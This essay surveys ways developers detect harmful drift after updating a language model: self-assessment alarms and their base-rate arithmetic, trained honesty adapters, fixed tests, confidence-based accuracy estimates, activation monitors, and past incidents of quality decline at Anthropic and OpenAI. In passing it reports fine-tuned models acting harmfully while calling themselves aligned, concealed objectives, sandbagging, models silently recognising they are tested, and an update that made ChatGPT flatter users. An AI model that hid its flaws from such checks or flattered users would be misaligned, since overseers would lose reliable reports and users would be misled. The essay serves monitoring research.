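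The training also reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions when they conflicted with the user's, from 72% to 61%. This may explain some of the admissions, since the developer had told the model to keep the objective secret, but the researchers doubt that it is the main reason.

Another experiment suggests this training can't reveal mistakes a model doesn't recognise. Li and colleagues chose difficult questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training it to label those answers false mostly failed to make it more honest about secret objectives. Training it to label them true, and the correct answers false, worked much better. The method seems to teach a model to report what it already treats as true or false, so it would be of little use for a model like the Llama damaged by social media posts, which couldn't find its own mistakes.

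It isn't clear whether trained honesty would survive further modification, because Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune their honest model again on harmful data. One of their control experiments gives reason to doubt that it would. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give some false answers without also training it to admit them, its accuracy at saying whether its own answers were true fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Training that teaches a model to make mistakes can therefore also damage its ability or willingness to admit them.

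Trained reporting adapters can also fail when the model they are attached to changes. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter made by Shenoy and colleagues on a model that inserts French phrases when it sees a French cue. The adapter described this behaviour correctly for nearly every question. When they fine-tuned the model to do the same thing with different LoRA settings, the adapter almost never worked. On two other behaviours, at least 99% of its answers confidently described the wrong behaviour.

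Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. Averaged over eight models, their adapters gave a correct description for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for Shenoy's adapter, and described behaviours the model didn't have in 29% of answers, compared with 59%. To test whether the adapter was only repeating its training data, they applied the method to a model at several points while the model was learning to answer in French after a secret code. The adapter rarely described this behaviour before the model had learned it, but did so for more than half of the questions afterwards. So the adapter's reports depend on the state of the model, but the developer has to keep the fine-tuning data and train a new adapter for each modified model.

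## Using self-assessment as a warning of drift

A developer can't test everything after every update to a model, so a warning that takes little effort to get would be useful even if it were sometimes wrong. One way to get such a warning is to ask the updated model about itself. How useful its answer is depends on its hit rate, its false-alarm rate, and how common harmful updates are.

### What an alarm is worth

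Suppose 50 of a developer's next 1,000 updates will make the model harmful. The model's self-assessment raises an alarm for 60% of those, and also for 10% of the 950 harmless ones. That gives 30 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only 24% of the alarms are right. The alarm stays silent for the other 875 updates, of which 20 are harmful, so silence lowers the risk only from 5% to about 2.3%. In general:

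share of alarms that are right = h × p ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of updates that are harmful. The table keeps p at 5% and changes the other two:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
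| 60% | 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 76% | 2.1% |
| 33% | 15.8% | 16.5 | 150 | 10% | 4.0% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm more believable, and raising the hit rate makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring. The last row uses the rates from Shenoy and colleagues' sandbagging test, and a developer would learn very little from an alarm that weak.

The 5% rate of harmful updates is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If only 0.5% of updates were harmful, 3% of the alarms in the first row would be correct.

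Even so, that alarm could help a developer decide what to examine first. If the developer's staff can investigate only 125 updates thoroughly, they would find 30 of the harmful ones by choosing the 125 that set off the alarm, and about 6 by choosing at random. Releasing the other 875 without any further tests would be a mistake.

### Drift that never sets off the alarm

A hit rate of 60% could mean that each harmful update has a 60% chance of setting off the alarm. It could also mean that 30 of the 50 harmful updates are of a kind that always sets it off, and the other 20 are of a kind that never does. The second is realistic, since some fine-tuned models act harmfully but consistently report being aligned.

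Asking the model again helps if its misses happen by chance. Two independent checks would miss 16% of harmful updates (0.4 × 0.4), and three would miss 6.4%. If the misses all come from one kind of drift, the model gives the same reassuring answer every time, and the miss rate stays at 40% however often the developer asks.

The average hit rate can also go out of date. If 40 of the next 50 harmful updates are of the silent kind, the hit rate falls to 20%, even though the alarm itself has not changed. A developer therefore needs a separate hit rate for each kind of drift, but can measure it only for the kinds that someone has thought to create and test.

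### When the damage reaches the report

A change that damages a skill can also damage the model's report about that skill, because the same weights produce both. This matters most when a developer combines several checks. Suppose that out of 50 harmful updates, self-assessment misses 40% and a separate test misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 8%, or 4 updates. But if every update that gets past the test also distorts the self-assessment enough to hide the damage, both miss 20%, or 10 updates. A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would then underestimate the combined miss rate by more than half.

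Two results provide some evidence of this kind of dependence. Agarwal's recipe model became less likely to name the ingredients it had learned to avoid. After Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give some false answers, it became worse at judging its own answers.

Dependence also means that a hit rate measured on mild damage may not hold for severe damage. When Khan and colleagues reduced the small Qwen model to 3 bits, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, yet its average confidence was higher than at 8 bits. An alarm based on falling confidence would have missed the worst case.

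Robots that detect damage to their own bodies avoid much of this problem. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that had to work out its own shape:

1. The robot makes a movement and records what its sensors measure.
2. Its software generates several candidate models of the body that could explain the measurements.
3. The software looks for a movement about which the candidates disagree, and the robot makes that movement next.
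4. After several rounds, the software uses the best candidate to plan a way of walking.

When the researchers removed part of a robot's leg, its self-model no longer matched the sensor readings. The software produced a new model that matched them and used it to find a different way of walking. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson had robots learn self-models from short videos of their own movements and use mismatches with those models to detect damage and recover from it.

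These robots have the parts that the Cognitive Awareness Model requires and, more importantly, the parts are separate. Removing a piece of a leg doesn't alter the software's record of how the leg used to move, and the sensors still measure the result of each movement. The separation isn't complete, since a faulty camera would also produce a mismatch between the record and the measurements, and the robot would need further evidence to tell which part had failed. A quantized language model has neither an unaltered record of its earlier behavior nor an unaffected way to measure its current behavior.

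### Supplying the missing comparison

A developer can get a similar reference point for a language model's self-assessment by asking the same questions before and after an update. Graded scores are better for this than yes-or-no answers. In the experiments by Weckauff and colleagues, the three harmful models that always identified with the safe AI system still rated themselves as more misaligned than the original model rated itself. An alarm triggered by a rating of 0.5 would miss all three, but one triggered by a rise of 0.2 would catch them.

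To choose that threshold, the developer has to measure how much the rating rises after sham updates, such as further training on harmless data. If one sham update in ten raises the rating by 0.2 or more, a threshold of 0.2 has a false-alarm rate of 10%. A rise of that size may not be unusual, because training on claims of consciousness raised some models' self-rated misalignment without making them noticeably more harmful.

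A fixed test with known answers measures performance without relying on what the model reports about itself. Using the same questions each time also makes the test more precise. Suppose a model gets 80% right before an update and 77% afterwards. With a different set of 1,000 questions each time, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of chance variation) is about 1.8 points, so the drop could easily be chance. With the same 1,000 questions, the developer can count how many answers changed. If 50 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the net loss is still 3 points, but the standard error is only 0.8 points. The changed answers also show which subjects the model got worse at.

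Such a test can reveal only problems that its questions cover, and rare harm takes many attempts to find. If an update makes 2% of a model's answers harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 64% in 50 attempts and 95% in 150. Weckauff and colleagues consider direct tests of behaviour more reliable than self-reports, but warn that a few samples can underestimate harm. In their experiments, every model gave harmful answers to more questions when it had ten attempts at each than when it had one.

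Many real tasks have no answer key. A developer can still give the same prompts to the updated model and an unmodified copy, then have the copy, or another model the update hasn't touched, judge the two sets of answers. The update can't have damaged this judge, and pairing the answers makes the task easier, as it did when Izawa and colleagues trained models to recognise quantized text. The updated model would be a poor judge. Weckauff and colleagues' fine-tuned models overestimated the harm in harmless answers and underestimated it in harmful ones, both when rating their own answers and when rating other models'.

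An unmodified copy may share the updated model's older mistakes, and it can't reliably judge answers beyond its own ability. Differences between the two are also harder to interpret after fine-tuning than after quantization. A quantized model should behave like the original, so any difference is a departure from the goal, but after fine-tuning on legal questions, many differences will be improvements. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish how closely a quantized model follows the original, which they measure, from whether it has become more correct, which they don't.

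### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Researchers have also tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new questions from its confidence alone. The best-known method comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They call it average thresholded confidence:

1. Test the model on questions with known answers. Suppose it gets 80% right.
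2. Find the confidence level t that 20% of its answers fall below, so that the share below t equals the error rate. Suppose t is 0.65.
3. Give the model new questions without known answers and count how often its confidence is above 0.65. If that happens for 70% of them, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

The number of answers below the threshold has to match the number of wrong answers, but they don't have to be the same answers. In tests on several sets of images and other data, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the researchers proved that no such method can work in general without some assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

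Their method was designed for new data and an unchanged model. With modification, the questions can stay the same while the model changes, so a threshold set for the old model may not suit the new one. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and a quantized version that gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Both choose the same option, but with a threshold of 0.65, the answer counts as an error before quantization and as a success afterwards. If this happened to 5% of answers, an accuracy estimate of 80% would rise to 85%, even if the model's actual accuracy had stayed the same or fallen.

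A simpler method assumes that accuracy changes by as much as average confidence does. For the Qwen model reduced to 3 bits, this method would have predicted a large improvement. It would have been nearly right for one of the 4-bit methods that Yang and colleagues tested and overestimated accuracy for another. A developer without an answer key could not have told which prediction to trust.

The developer can reset the threshold t by testing the modified model on questions with known answers. After that, average confidence could help reveal when users start asking harder questions. It can't replace the test after each update, because the test establishes how the new model's confidence relates to its accuracy.

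### Reading the model's internal activity

A developer can train a separate program to predict a model's failures from its activations instead of its output. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a predictor called Gnosis with about 5 million weights. It reads the model's final-layer activations and attention patterns over a whole answer, compresses both into short summaries, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. To train it, they had each model answer about 14,000 maths problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, and marked the answers automatically. They kept the models' weights fixed.

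For the smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis separated right answers from wrong ones better than two simpler signals did:

| Signal | AUROC, maths | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, academic exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Trained probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 in maths across the models in the main comparison. It usually did better than much larger models used as judges, but on maths answers from gpt-oss-20B, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85. Gnosis also works on unfinished answers, and came close to its best accuracy after seeing 40% of an answer.

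Self-assessment is useful as a warning of drift only if it still works after an update. The closest evidence comes from Ghasemabadi and Niu, who trained Gnosis on the 1.7-billion-weight model and used it to judge a 4-billion-weight relative. Its AUROC was 0.93 in maths, 0.86 in trivia and 0.81 on the exam, compared with 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for a version trained on the larger model. This is encouraging, because a lightly quantized copy should resemble its original more closely than those two models resemble each other. But Gnosis transferred less well between models that write in different styles, such as a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned one, and fine-tuning often changes a model's style.

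Averaging Gnosis's predictions would give another estimate of accuracy without an answer key. Its calibration error ranged from 4 to 17 points in the main comparison, which is larger than many of the losses a developer would want to detect. A change in the average could still indicate a change in accuracy if that error stayed the same after an update, but Ghasemabadi and Niu tested Gnosis on different models and subjects, not on a model before and after modification.

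A model's activations may also reveal harm that its self-description leaves out. Weckauff and colleagues report that classifiers trained to recognise harmful answers from activations worked well on models they were not trained on, although half of the harmful models described themselves as safe. A developer might therefore train a classifier on deliberately corrupted copies of a model and use it to check later updates. The researchers call their classifier analysis preliminary, and their models all started from the same weights.

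A classifier detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of a model turns an activation into a text description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text must carry information about the activation. Because training doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

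They used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which Claude's activations indicated that it recognised it was being tested, although it hadn't said so. This is a problem for fixed tests because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A good result after an update then wouldn't show that the model behaves well with real users.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that monitors of internal activity are becoming more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider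 these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Such monitors reduce the dependence problem but do not remove it. Updating the model leaves the monitor's weights unchanged, but it can shift the activations the monitor reads. The developer would therefore also need to check the monitor after each update, using answers already known to be right or wrong, harmful or harmless.

### How developers found real declines

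In several documented cases, users noticed a decline before the developer identified it. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* says that the software sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some answers, and chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its worst point, on August 31. Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes on September 12.

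Anthropic's tests missed problems that users were reporting. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, which is that this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users see a mistake even if the model then corrects it, but a test that marks only the final answer gives the model full credit.

Averaging can also hide this kind of fault. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers and lose 10 points of accuracy, the users who sent them experience the full loss, but the overall average falls by only 1.6 points, which is close to the chance variation in a test of 1,000 questions.

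A model's confidence might not have revealed all of these faults either. If software computes the right probabilities but then picks the wrong token, the error does not appear in the probabilities. Comparing the probabilities with the chosen tokens could reveal it, since unlikely tokens would appear too often.

The decline in Claude Code in spring 2026 also had three causes, one of which was the bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic gives these dates:

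| Change | In effect | What led Anthropic to reverse or fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | User reports, followed by more than a week of investigation |
| Prompt telling Claude to keep its text short | April 16 to April 20 | A broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop |

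Before the first change, Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly lower performance at medium effort, and the company accepted the loss in exchange for faster answers. The third change had passed several weeks of testing, and the drop in performance appeared only when Anthropic ran more tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time.

Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like inconsistent quality. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. User reports are therefore also an imperfect warning, and acting on them slowly can alienate users. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

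Claude Opus 4.7 later found the deletion bug, but it did so by reading the faulty change and the surrounding code, which Anthropic had given it. Opus 4.6, one of the two models the bug had affected, did not find it.

Users can report only what they notice. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI had tested the update before release but learned of the problem only from user reports. Extreme flattery is easy to recognise, though some users may like it. Slightly worse medical or legal advice may look good to the person who asked for it.

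Since the 2026 problems, Anthropic has said it will run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence. A gradual release can provide a comparison group, which complaints alone do not. If a randomly chosen 5% of users receive an update while the rest keep the old version, the developer can compare complaints, corrections and abandoned tasks in the two groups over the same days. A rise in complaints caused by the update would appear mainly among the users who received it, while a general rise would appear in both groups.
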